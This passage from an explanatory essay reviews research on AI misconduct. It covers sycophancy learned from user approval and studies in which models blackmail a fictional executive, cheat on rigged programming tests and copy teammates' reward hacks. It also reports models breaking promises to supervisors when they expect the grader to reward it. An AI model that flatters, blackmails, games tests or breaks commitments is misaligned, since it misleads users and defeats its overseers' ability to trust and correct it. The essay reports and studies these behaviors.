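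Approval also influenced the decision to release the model. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users, who seemed to like it, and its other tests generally looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behavior was slightly off, but the company had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday the problem was clear, and on Monday OpenAI began to restore the previous version.

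This case shows that the problem can occur outside simulations, in a widely used product. But it doesn't show how much of the flattery came from the thumbs-up signal. OpenAI had also changed how the model used memory and newer data, and it presented its explanation as an early assessment. It did not publish a comparison with the same update without the user feedback.

Later models did better on at least one OpenAI test. Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Offline Evaluation Set* lists scores of 14.5 for GPT-4o and 5.2 for the standard version of GPT-5, where lower is better.

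### How sycophantic are the models of 2026?

In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) wrote 3,298 messages designed to tempt a model into agreeing with a claim. Because agreement is sycophantic only if the user is wrong or the claim is doubtful, they recorded whether each claim deserved agreement. They then counted how often 14 models failed to challenge a claim that needed correction.

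The rates ranged from 0.18% to 47.88% across models that included several from early 2026, such as Claude 4.6 Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and older ones such as GPT-4o Mini. A range this wide suggests that sycophancy in chatbots is avoidable, and it makes a single average for AI systems nearly meaningless.

All 14 models became more sycophantic when a one-paragraph profile of the user preceded the message. The increase averaged 7 percentage points and ranged from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of someone else made little difference. Many chatbots now remember their users, so they may be more sycophantic in everyday use than in tests without a profile. But the profiles were invented and the messages were written to provoke agreement, so the figures don't show how common sycophancy is in ordinary conversations.

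The models also agreed more with people who seemed unwilling to hear another view. Without profiles, the average rate was 34.2% for these users and 14.0% for those who seemed most open to disagreement.

Other evidence about recent models is mixed. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic than Sonnet 4.6, although it added a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. A Stanford study found that almost half of the known weaknesses of language models had faded, on average 16 months after researchers first described them, but three had grown stronger. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* that one of those three is agreeing with users. Both findings could be true if some companies have worked on the problem much harder than others, which Meta's results also suggest.

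### How much of it comes from approval?

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that people prefer answers that agree with them and that training passes this preference on to the model. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested whether people have this preference, using three collections of human ratings. In one, from Anthropic, raters preferred the more agreeable answer in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, and in the rest the two answers were equally agreeable. The gap was slightly smaller in the second collection and almost disappeared in the third, at 15.8% versus 14.3%. The preference for agreement was often strongest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had stated a fact correctly.

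Who does the rating seems to matter. When a user made a mistaken claim about a moral or personal matter, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on answers to their own questions, favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 percentage points. Annotators for the third collection, which was designed to capture diverse values, slightly favored the less agreeable one. The two groups rated different conversations, so the comparison is not exact, but it suggests that rewarding a system for approval from the person it flatters is riskier than rewarding it for ratings by someone else.

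In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) studied when sycophancy appears during training. They took three small models whose developers have published a copy from each training stage, and ran three sycophancy tests on each copy. After fine-tuning on example answers, but before preference training, the models already showed at least 92% of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

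Some sycophancy was present before preference training. Copies of the models that had only learned to predict text often gave up a correct answer when a user objected. In one of the three models, agreement with users' opinions increased most after preference training, during reinforcement learning that rewarded answers a program could check and did not use human approval.

These results make it unlikely that preference training is the main source of sycophancy in these three models. Human approval could still have contributed indirectly, because larger models trained on preferences had written much of the example data, and the small models could have learned flattery from them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this and caution that larger models may behave differently.

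Training experiments give better evidence about causes because researchers can change the reward and keep everything else the same. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with a small Llama model, using another language model as the grader. They chose 20 values likely to make a grader favor sycophantic answers, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a model write the grading rules. The rules for supportiveness rewarded answers to users that "validate their views". For each value, they trained one copy of the Llama model with a grader that emphasized it and another with a grader that emphasized its opposite.

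In all 20 pairs, the copy whose grader emphasized the value agreed inappropriately more often. The average difference was small (39.9% versus 36.9%), but it grew during training. Of 20 other values the researchers picked at random, some increased inappropriate agreement and others reduced it. A grader's preferences can therefore make a model more sycophantic even if nobody mentions flattery, but not every well-meant rule has this effect.

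### When both sides learn

The experiment with graders resembles a functional analysis, with a model in place of the child. Another party's reaction determines what the chatbots do more often, as it does for the children who hurt themselves for attention.

Chatbot users seem to learn as well, as parents do in the coercive exchanges that Gerald Patterson described. Lee (2026), in *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가*, describes a study that Myra Cheng, Dan Jurafsky and colleagues published in Science in March 2026. They gave 11 models real requests for advice and found that people endorsed the user's behavior 39% of the time, while the models endorsed it 49 percentage points more often. In experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic chatbot made participants more certain that they were right and less willing to apologize. They also trusted that chatbot more and were more eager to use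 it again.

Flattery thus gives users a reason to come back, and their approval can reinforce it. This loop can leave both users and the people around them worse off. But Cheng and colleagues tested only how flattery affects users. Whether users' approval leads to more flattery depends on whether a company trains its models on what users like.

The loop also works more slowly with a chatbot than in a family. A child can learn from each response, whereas a chatbot's policy usually changes only when the company retrains it. The new policy then affects every user, including those who never clicked a thumbs-up. Unlike a parent, the company can undo the change by restoring an older version, as OpenAI did.

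The most important difference is that a child who screams for attention may be acting on an inborn need to belong, whereas the training rule is enough to explain the booking chatbot's lies. We don't have to assume that the chatbot needed or enjoyed approval.

A defender of the no-drives argument could reply that drives are still involved, because the users have them. People enjoy praise and dislike bad news, perhaps partly because of how they evolved, and training passes the effects on to the model. This is probably right about deployed chatbots, but the argument still fails, because a learned tendency to lie about bookings is a motive in the simplest sense, wherever the reward came from. In the simulations, even the users who gave the thumbs-up were language models imitating people.

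## Do AI systems pick up misconduct from human writing and from each other?

A language model can learn to misbehave without anyone rewarding it for that. Before anyone grades its answers, it has learned to predict stories, news reports and forum discussions in which people lie, threaten and cheat. Once deployed, it may also see how other AI agents got their results. Experiments show that both kinds of exposure can lead to misconduct. Human writing leaves patterns inside a model that affect its choices much as desperation affects a person's, and agents that rarely cheat alone often cheat after seeing a teammate succeed by cheating. But writing can also improve a model's behavior, and at least one model copied no cheats when tested.

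### Desperation without a body

Knowing what people feel makes it easier to predict what they will do. A desperate character in a novel, for example, makes different choices from a calm one. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) therefore looked for traces of emotions inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models.

The researchers started with 171 words for emotions. For each one, the model wrote about 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. As the model processed the stories, the researchers recorded its internal activity, a long list of numbers that changes with each word of the text. They averaged the numbers over all the stories about one emotion, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed whatever also varied in emotionally neutral text. This left one characteristic pattern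 for each emotion.

The patterns respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. As the dose of painkiller a user reported taking rose to a life-threatening level, the "afraid" pattern grew stronger and the "calm" pattern grew weaker, even though the rest of the message stayed the same.

The researchers could also strengthen or weaken a pattern while the model worked, which they call steering. Because they change nothing else, steering can show whether the pattern affects the model's behavior. In one test, the model played an e-mail assistant at a fictional company. It learned from the company's e-mails that another AI system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement was having an affair. According to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), an early version of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail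 in 22% of attempts at scenarios like this one. Strengthening the "desperate" pattern raised that rate, and strengthening the "calm" pattern lowered it. The version Anthropic released rarely uses blackmail.

Other emotion patterns had effects that would make sense in a person. Moderate activation of the anger pattern increased blackmail, but strong activation led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Weakening the "nervous" pattern also increased blackmail, as if this had removed a restraint.

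The same two patterns affected cheating. The researchers gave the model programming tasks that it could not complete honestly, such as adding up a list of numbers within an impossibly short time. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger after each failure, peaked when the model considered cheating, and faded once the cheat passed the tests. The model cheated more often when steered toward desperation and less often when steered toward calm. Sometimes it cheated under desperate steering while its written reasoning stayed composed and methodical, so a person reading that reasoning would have had no warning.

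Others have tried similar experiments on Google's Gemma models. In *Steering Blackmail Through a Model's Emotional State*, Gemma 3 12B blackmailed the executive in 67% of runs without steering, 13% when steered toward calm and 80% when steered toward desperation. Each condition had only 15 to 20 runs, so the increase amounts to two or three extra cases and may be due to chance, but the decrease is probably real. At twice the strength, calm steering ended the blackmail and 73% of the outputs still made sense, while steering with random patterns of the same size turned every output into nonsense. Incoherence alone therefore doesn't explain why the blackmail stopped. *Gemotions* found a much weaker effect in the larger Gemma4-31B, which blackmailed in 82% of runs with added calm, 86% without steering and 89% with added desperation.

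Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything. They found no sign of a lasting mood, because the patterns follow whatever emotion matters to the text at that moment, including the emotions of a character in a story the model is writing. Critics on social media still accused Anthropic of treating software as human, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*. The company answers that "desperate" refers to a specific, measurable pattern whose effects researchers can test. That seems a fair defense of the word, because the results would be the same if the researchers had numbered the patterns instead of naming them.

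The no-drives argument is right that such a model has no adrenaline and no body to protect, but learning to predict people who have bodies gave it something that pushes its choices in the direction a biological drive would. A defender of the argument could reasonably call this a secondhand copy of a drive, but would then be conceding that an AI system can have the behavioral effects of a drive without the biology. Sofroniew and colleagues presume that models also learn representations of hunger and tiredness from human text, although AI assistants rarely express these outside role-play. Hunger may matter less because an assistant's work often involves deadlines and failed tests but seldom involves missed meals.

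### Training on a personality test

Human writing also links certain traits. In stories and in life, a person who enjoys manipulating people is more likely to lie and to care little about others' pain. If a model has learned such links, training it to express one of these traits could bring out the others.

Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, tested this with three traits that psychologists often study together. Narcissism is an inflated sense of one's importance, psychopathy involves a lack of feeling for others, and Machiavellianism is a readiness to manipulate people. A "model organism" here is an AI model that researchers deliberately give a flaw to study it, as biologists study diseases in mice.

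The training material came from questionnaires that psychologists use to measure these traits in people. Each example contained one statement, a question about how the model would respond to it, and the answer that scores highest for the trait, either "strongly agree" or "strongly disagree". The researchers reworded some statements so that half the answers were "agree" and half "disagree", which prevented the models from just learning to agree. The Machiavellian set had 36 statements, the narcissistic set 40 and the psychopathic set up to 64. A combined "dark" set had about 140.

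Lulla and colleagues fine-tuned seven models from OpenAI, Google and Meta on these sets, and then gave them tests that were not in the training material. The models had to decide whether to take harmful actions in moral dilemmas, and whether to lie to someone for their own gain. The table shows averages over the seven models:

| | Before | Machiavellian | Narcissistic | Psychopathic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
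| Chose harm when its benefits couldn't justify it | 22.3% | 54.0% | 40.3% | 50.2% | 44.3% |
| Chose harm that might serve a greater good | 49.6% | 71.2% | 67.5% | 70.6% | 71.9% |
| Lies for gain, out of three chances | 1.03 | 1.43 | 1.62 | 1.53 | 1.44 |

The models also scored lower on emotional empathy. One part of an empathy questionnaire concerns pleasure in other people's pain, and a higher score means more empathy. The Machiavellian models' average on this part fell from 4.64 to 2.39 out of 5. When the researchers trained the models on the opposite answers, their scores for the dark traits fell below their starting level.

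Training a model on a few dozen questionnaire answers can double its tendency to choose harm. The models can't have learned the connection between the attitudes in those answers and lying from 36 statements, so they very likely had already learned it from human text. The training seems to have selected a type of person rather than a single trait, since all the dark versions, including the narcissistic and psychopathic ones, scored highest on Machiavellianism.

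The parallel with people is looser than Lulla and colleagues suggest. They also tested 318 people and point out that more narcissistic people tended to lie more for gain, just as the narcissistic models lied most. But their statistical model predicted new people's narcissism no better than guessing the average. The AI models only answered short multiple-choice questions, and saying that one would harm someone is different from doing it. Fine-tuning on such short answers also made the models worse at following instructions in general, so nobody could have used them as agents in that condition. Because the researchers chose the dark answers on purpose, the experiment shows how easily training can bring out antisocial behavior but not how often this happens by accident.

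### Advice and stories that improve behavior

If human writing teaches models to misbehave, different writing might teach them not to. Anthropic had reason to try this because its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed people in tests like the one with the e-mail assistant. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered whether the company's later training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They concluded that the problem was mostly a gap in that training, which consisted largely of conversations with users and did not show the model how to behave as an agent with tools and a goal of its own. Without that guidance, the model seems to have treated the test as the beginning of a dramatic story and acted as an AI system in such a story would. Many of the stories it had learned from were science fiction about AI systems that turn against people.

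The researchers tested a prediction of this explanation by giving Claude Sonnet 4 an opportunity to sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved more often when the AI system in the scenario had a name other than Claude, which fits the idea that it was falling back on what it had learned about AI characters in general.

The researchers first trained Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an AI system faced a similar temptation and resisted it. The average rate of misbehavior across tests of blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained why the system resisted, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much training text it fell to about 1%.

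Another set of examples had about the same effect with 3 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) as the examples with explanations had with 85 million. In the smaller set, a user faced an ethical dilemma, such as whether to break a rule to reach a reasonable goal, and the model gave thoughtful advice. The model itself faced no temptation and used no tools. The effect depended on the quality of the advice. Claude had revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave and why, and without that last revision the rate was 19%.

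Stories helped too. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories, also written by AI, in which AI systems behaved admirably. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although many of the stories were about ordinary difficult conversations and none were specifically about blackmail. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The stories described the characters' thoughts as well as their actions, and often showed them staying calm or handling criticism well. The researchers suspect this emotional content matters, but acknowledge that any stories about kind AI systems might work.

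Bandura's preschoolers copied an adult's remarks as well as the attacks, and these models evidently learned more from a story than its plot. The result also partly supports those who argue from AI's lack of biological drives, because other text can weaken a tendency that comes from text, while no text can remove a person's hunger.

However, this research covers a limited set of temptations. Kutasov and colleagues do not expect the method to stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewards cheating. A few months later, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) described leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabeled data or coached whistleblowers while working as agents. Better examples can't cover every situation in which a model might fall back on worse ones.

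### One accepted cheat

Human text influences a model during training, but agents can also influence each other afterward. Companies increasingly have agents work in teams, where each reads and builds on what the others have done. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 experiments testing whether cheating spreads in such teams. The experiments involved 20,111 agents, counting each agent once for every round it worked in.

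Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that every correct program would fail. For example, the test might expect 13 when the program should return 12. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code just to satisfy a particular test, and told agents to write "ABORT" and explain if they could not do the task. An agent could honestly submit correct code that failed or report the problem, or it could cheat by writing code that passed the faulty test.

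When agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put such agents in teams of 4 or 16 that shared a record of each member's code. A program labeled code "accepted" if it passed the tests and "rejected" if it did not. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to a sentence in the team instructions telling agents that code passing the visible tests is accepted. In a separate experiment, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated when their instructions included that sentence, compared with 4 of 68 agents in teams whose instructions did not.

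From the second round on, agents could read their teammates' submissions. Of those that found cheating in an accepted submission, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that found only honest work.

Those two figures probably exaggerate the effect of the example. They seem to come from teams in which the agents wrote the record themselves, and some problems may tempt everyone more than others. On such a problem, a teammate is more likely to have cheated already, and the next agent would be more likely to cheat even without seeing it. A later experiment avoided this difficulty because Vaid decided what was in the record:

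| Accepted cheats in the record | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

One example of accepted cheating was enough to make all three models usually cheat, and further examples had less effect. Most of the Dutch pupils who followed others at the traffic light needed far more examples.

The effect appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested and in two smaller models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was the exception. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it still followed the rule in all 84 cases and reported the faulty test each time.

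### Rejections and warnings

Vaid tested whether agents stop copying a cheat when they see that it was caught. He showed agents identical code and changed only what the record said about it. Agents copied the cheat much less often when the record marked it as rejected, but most still copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalized the cheater reduced copying from 96% to 68%.

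Agents still cheated when the reviewer understood the code. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the submissions and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Other agents then saw the cheats in the record, nearly all marked as rejected, and 59 of 172 (34%) cheated. So a company that detects a cheat but leaves it where other agents can read it may still spread it. Vaid suggests testing whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would help, since the experiments did not test this.

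Warnings from honest agents worked better, especially before the record had accepted the cheat. When the record did not label the cheat, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut cheating from 54 of 84 agents to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 20% of agents cheated after such a warning if the cheat was unlabeled, but 82% did if the record had already accepted it. Warnings from more than one honest agent also helped. With one cheater on the team, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody warned them, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

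The warning also had to appear in the chat to have much effect. An honest agent's note in the shared record, saying that it had given up because of the faulty test, made almost no difference. Agents cheated about as often when the cheater recommended its method in the chat as when it said nothing.

### Permission or a method?

Vaid offers two explanations for the copying. Agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, because it shows that the system tolerates breaking the rule. They may also copy it simply because it shows them code that passes when every program that follows the rule fails.

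There is good evidence that permission increases cheating. The sentence about acceptance increased cheating even when the record was empty and there was no method to copy. Agents also copied identical code at different rates depending on its label, so the label itself must have had an effect. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as their reason for copying, though such statements can leave out the real cause.

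Vaid also looked for activity inside Llama-3.1-8B that distinguishes being told that cheating is allowed (scored as 1) from working alone (scored as 0). Seeing a cheat labeled as accepted scored 0.49, and seeing the same cheat without a label scored 0.35. The difference is in the expected direction, but the margins of error overlap, so this result adds little to the evidence from the experiments with labels.

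Permission can't be the whole explanation, because most agents also copied cheats that were marked as rejected in the record. Learning a method from the examples would explain this. In the first experiment, an anonymous snippet of cheating code raised the number of agents that cheated from 4 of 60 to 12 of 60, and attributing the same code to an accepted teammate made no further difference. The cheaters wrote their own versions, so they had picked up the idea and not just the text.

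Agents also seem more likely to cheat when they learn that honest work fails. In one experiment, agents saw a record of six honest teammates whose correct code had failed, with no examples of cheating. Of these agents, 14% cheated, while none did when the record was empty. The agents could learn from the failures that an honest program would not pass, but not how to cheat or that cheating was allowed. This fits Bandura's view that other people's results mainly provide information.

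Both explanations probably hold, and people too are more likely to break a rule when they see others break it with approval. People may also copy their friends because they want to belong, but the agents' behavior in these experiments can be explained without that desire. A model trained to continue text tends to follow the patterns in the text it is given, so a record full of accepted cheating makes further cheating more likely.

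### How far cheating spreads

Vaid used released models without training them further, so whatever the agents picked up existed only in the text they were reading. Some agents went on to a second problem with a new, empty record. Of those that had seen an accepted cheat in the first record, 70% cheated on the second problem, compared with 32% of those whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect therefore disappeared when the conversation wasn't carried over, whereas a person who learns to cheat carries the habit to the next job.

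To test how far cheating could spread from one agent, Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the code of six neighbors from the previous round, without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On the first problem, cheating among the other agents rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbor, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. When the honest agents posted warnings, cheating reached only 12%.

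On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, and Vaid does not explain why the cheat failed to spread there. The result means that a cheater in the network is not enough to make cheating spread, and that findings from one problem may not apply to another.

Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, worked out when cheating should grow as agents pass their code along. Suppose that each agent sees k pieces of code that passed the tests, and that a small share x of all such code is a cheat. The chance that an agent sees a cheat is then about k × x. If θ is the probability that an agent cheats after seeing exactly one, then about k × x × θ of all attempts will be new cheats. To find their share of the code that passes, divide by u, the agents' success rate when they see no cheats:

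next x ≈ (k × θ / u) × x

Cheating grows if the factor in brackets is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1. With five examples in view and a 10% chance of copying, the factor is 0.63 if agents can solve 80% of the tasks honestly, but 1.25 if they can solve only 40%. Honest solutions dilute the cheats, so cheating could spread among the same agents on hard tasks even if it dies out on easy ones. The formula applies only while cheats are rare, and it assumes that agents never cheat without an example, though Vaid's agents did.

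Hu and colleagues also observed this kind of spread. They trained two small models until they cheated regularly, then passed the models' code along chains of ordinary agents. On hard tasks, cheating often continued after the original cheater had left the chain. In chains of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, one cheat became more common, and code comments justifying it became more frequent and more persuasive. These comments resemble the excuses people make for breaking rules. When GPT-5.5 agents outside the chain retried a task they had failed, they adopted the original version of this cheat in about 4 to 5% of cases and the sixth agent's version in 25 to 30%. The comments may explain the increase, but the later code may also have differed in other ways.

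Cheaters can gain influence even if nobody copies them. Hu and colleagues had a coordinating agent assign each task to one of four programmers after seeing how often each programmer's past work had passed. Several coordinators chose the cheating programmer more often than they chose an honest version of the same model. The coordinators did not cheat themselves, but they chose programmers by their visible results, and the cheater's results looked good.

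### Which models copy?

The two studies disagree about which companies' models are most likely to copy a cheat. Hu and colleagues showed agents up to ten examples from other tasks. With ten examples of the cheat that agents copied more often, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 copied it in 84.9% of its submissions, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5%, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 0.4%. In Vaid's experiments, OpenAI's models copied cheats readily, while Anthropic's did not.

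The two studies may conflict partly because they tested different versions of Claude. Vaid tested only one Anthropic model, Claude Opus 5.5, which is newer than the Claude models in the other study. Hu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5 copied at a rate of 17.4%, far less often than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic's models may have improved over time.

The tasks also differed, because an honest program could pass in Hu and colleagues' experiments but never in Vaid's. An agent that can solve a problem has less reason to cheat. GPT-5.5 did cheat more after it had failed and received the test results, in up to 29.5% of such cases, so a low rate on the first attempt can be misleading. Hu and colleagues point out that a low rate can also reflect a lack of skill, because some of the weaker models may not have recognized the cheat or been able to reproduce it. That is an unlikely explanation for Claude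 Opus 5.5, which understood the faulty test well enough to report it every time. But the same model often cheated in peralice's tests.

Vaid's results have other limits. Most of the agents used one model, GPT-5.6 Luna. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test. We still don't know how often a first cheat appears in an ordinary company's team of agents, or whether fraud or dangerous shortcuts would spread in the same way as rigged code.

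A small test under more ordinary conditions found no copying. Mawer (2026), in *Do AI Coding Agents Cheat on Tests?*, built a small program for an online shop and had Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, try to fix a failing test 200 times. Two tests implied a sales tax of 15%, but a third required a total of 116 for a price of 100, so no single tax rate could satisfy all three. In some versions, the code already contained a similar cheat, with a comment saying that the team had approved it. Claude Code did not add a cheat of its own in any of the 200 runs.

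Mawer concludes that agents learn to cheat from the rules for accepting work rather than from old code. That is possible, but the test used only two Claude models, Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and Vaid's Claude model did not copy cheats either. The result may therefore reflect how Claude behaves more than how ordinary code affects agents. In 80 of the runs, the agent worked on code that contained the old cheat, and every time it left the cheat where the next agent could read it.

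## Does learned cheating grow into a general disposition?

An agent that copies a teammate's cheat mostly loses the habit when the conversation ends. Training changes the model itself, so a model that learned to cheat on programming tests carries what it learned into every later task. That may be something narrow, such as a trick for one kind of test, or something broad, such as a readiness to deceive anyone who grades it. The difference matters because Boudry argues, in a narrower defense of the no-drives argument, that current models lack dispositions that are stable across contexts. People's dishonesty is less consistent across situations than one might expect. In language models, the effects of narrow training in bad behavior can spread surprisingly far, though often only to settings that resemble the training.

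### How consistent are dishonest people?

In the 1920s, the American researchers Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave nearly 11,000 schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie and steal. In one test, the children marked their own papers with an answer key, not knowing that the researchers had already copied their original answers. In another, they had to put pencil marks inside small circles with their eyes closed, which hardly anyone can do well without peeking. Other tests used athletic contests, party games and homework.

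Hartshorne and May found that few children were always honest or always dishonest. The average correlation between cheating on one kind of test and cheating on another was only about 0.23, so a child who altered answers in class might report a true score in a sports contest. The correlation was much higher between two tests that offered the same way to cheat. They concluded that honesty is mainly a set of habits that children learn for particular situations.

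That went too far, because a single test is a poor measure of any trait. If two tests correlate at r on average, a child's average over k tests should correlate with the same child's average over k other tests at

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.23 and ten tests on each side, the correlation between the two totals is 2.3 / 3.07, or about 0.75. So a single act of cheating only weakly predicts what a child will do next time, while a record of many occasions is a good predictor of conduct across later ones. In 1963, Roger Burton reanalyzed some of the original data and found a general tendency toward honesty that accounted for roughly 40% of the differences.

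Later studies also support a modest general tendency. In a 1964 study, *College Cheating as a Function of Subject and Situational Variables*, Hetherington and Feldman gave 78 students three exams on which they could cheat. Forty-six cheated, most of them more than once. *Who lies?*, Daniel Heck and colleagues' reanalysis of 16 experiments with 5,002 people, found that people who scored high on the trait of honesty-humility cheated less. Other broad personality traits did little to improve predictions of who would cheat.

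None of this shows that cheating in one place causes cheating in another, because the same people may have been less honest all along. A 2015 study of escalation by David Welsh, Lisa Ordóñez and colleagues addressed that question by letting people overstate how many problems they had solved in three rounds. For some, the pay per problem rose from 25 cents to $1 and then to $2.50. Others could earn money only in the last round, also at $2.50 per problem. In that round, about 60% of the first group cheated, compared with about 30% of the second.

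Neil Garrett, Tali Sharot and colleagues reported a possible reason in 2016. Their participants advised a partner on how many pennies were in a jar and could gain by misleading them. The lies grew over time, while the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, responded to them less. The more the response fell, the larger the next lie tended to be. If discomfort restrains people and wears off with practice, a small lie would make a larger one easier. But both experiments tracked lying only within a single task, so they can't show that someone who pads a score will later steal.

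### Two copies with opposite beliefs

A model that completes tasks because users want it to will behave the same way as one that completes them because the grader rewards it, as long as the grader rewards what users want. Researchers from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, devised a way to tell the two apart in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026). They define reward-seeking as how much a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

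Telling a model directly what the grader prefers doesn't work well, because the model may recognize the instruction as a test. In one trial, GPT-5.5 recognized the test and wrote the code that users were said to prefer. The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs by fine-tuning them on invented articles, memos and manuals, about 4,600 for each belief. These documents described what the grader or another party preferred but never how an AI system behaved, so the models had no AI behavior to imitate.

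The measurement works like this:

1. The researchers choose a matter of programming style with no right answer, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks.
2. They train one copy of the model on documents in which the grader rewards double marks and users prefer single ones.
3. They train a second copy on documents in which the two preferences are reversed.
4. They give both copies the same programming tasks and subtract the second copy's rate of double marks from the first copy's.

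Suppose the first copy uses double marks 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap of 40 percentage points means the model leans toward the grader. A negative gap would mean it leans toward users, and a gap of zero would mean both beliefs have equal influence.

The second party is needed because models infer one party's wishes from another's. In an early version with only one party, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership adopted a style required by a fictional European law because it reasoned that the leadership must support the law. When the documents describe the grader and users as openly in conflict, a model can no longer follow the grader while believing that users want the same thing.

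Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. They had trained one version to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time. But on three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader. The researchers suspect that the training had not fully overcome the original model's tendency to favor the grader.

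### A promise to a supervisor

They then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning that produced OpenAI's o3 model. This training aimed only to make the model more capable. The checkpoints had received no safety training, so the results don't describe the version of o3 that the public used.

Averaged over 14 sets of programming tasks, the model favored the grader's preferences more at late checkpoints than at early ones, though the increase was clear on some tasks and uncertain on others. When the documents instead described a conflict between users and OpenAI's leadership, or between either of them and European law, the model's tendency to favor one side changed much less. A general readiness to believe invented documents would have affected all these comparisons, so it can't easily explain the increase.

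The researchers also tested something more serious than quotation marks. A supervisor made the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model then had to choose between keeping its promise and completing a programming task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. These are the rates at which they broke the promise:

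| | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

Højmark and colleagues prefer to compare odds, the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, because a percentage can't go above 100 or below 0. Believing that the grader rewards completion, rather than believing the opposite, multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and about 68 at the late one.

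The late checkpoint had broken its promise about as often before it learned from the documents, so they did not make it dishonest. Once it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, it broke its promise only 9% of the time, even though its developer's leadership supposedly wanted the task done. It therefore did what it believed the grader rewarded, whether that meant lying or being honest. In one record, which the researchers chose for its clarity, the late checkpoint recalled that the leadership condemned broken commitments, reasoned that the grader would run tests, and decided to make the promise and break it. A second task, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar pattern.

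Learning to cheat seems to strengthen this tendency. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, used reinforcement learning to train two models that passed programming tasks by altering the test files. Højmark and colleagues compared each model with its original version on a style choice in short programs. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 in the trained version. In Kimi K2.5, it rose only from 2 to 15.

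The documents were about style and did not mention the cheats these models had learned. Training that taught gpt-oss-120b to rig tests evidently also made it follow the grader where there was nothing to rig, which is good evidence of a broader disposition. The evidence from Kimi is weaker, perhaps because the documents were about OpenAI's grader and another company made Kimi. Redwood Research had also noticed that the training affected Kimi less.

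The o3 results come from a single training run, and nearly all the tasks were short. Fine-tuning on millions of words of fiction about graders could also change a model in unintended ways. But a side effect could produce the same results only if it grew during o3's training, and mainly for comparisons that involve the grader.

### When narrow training spreads

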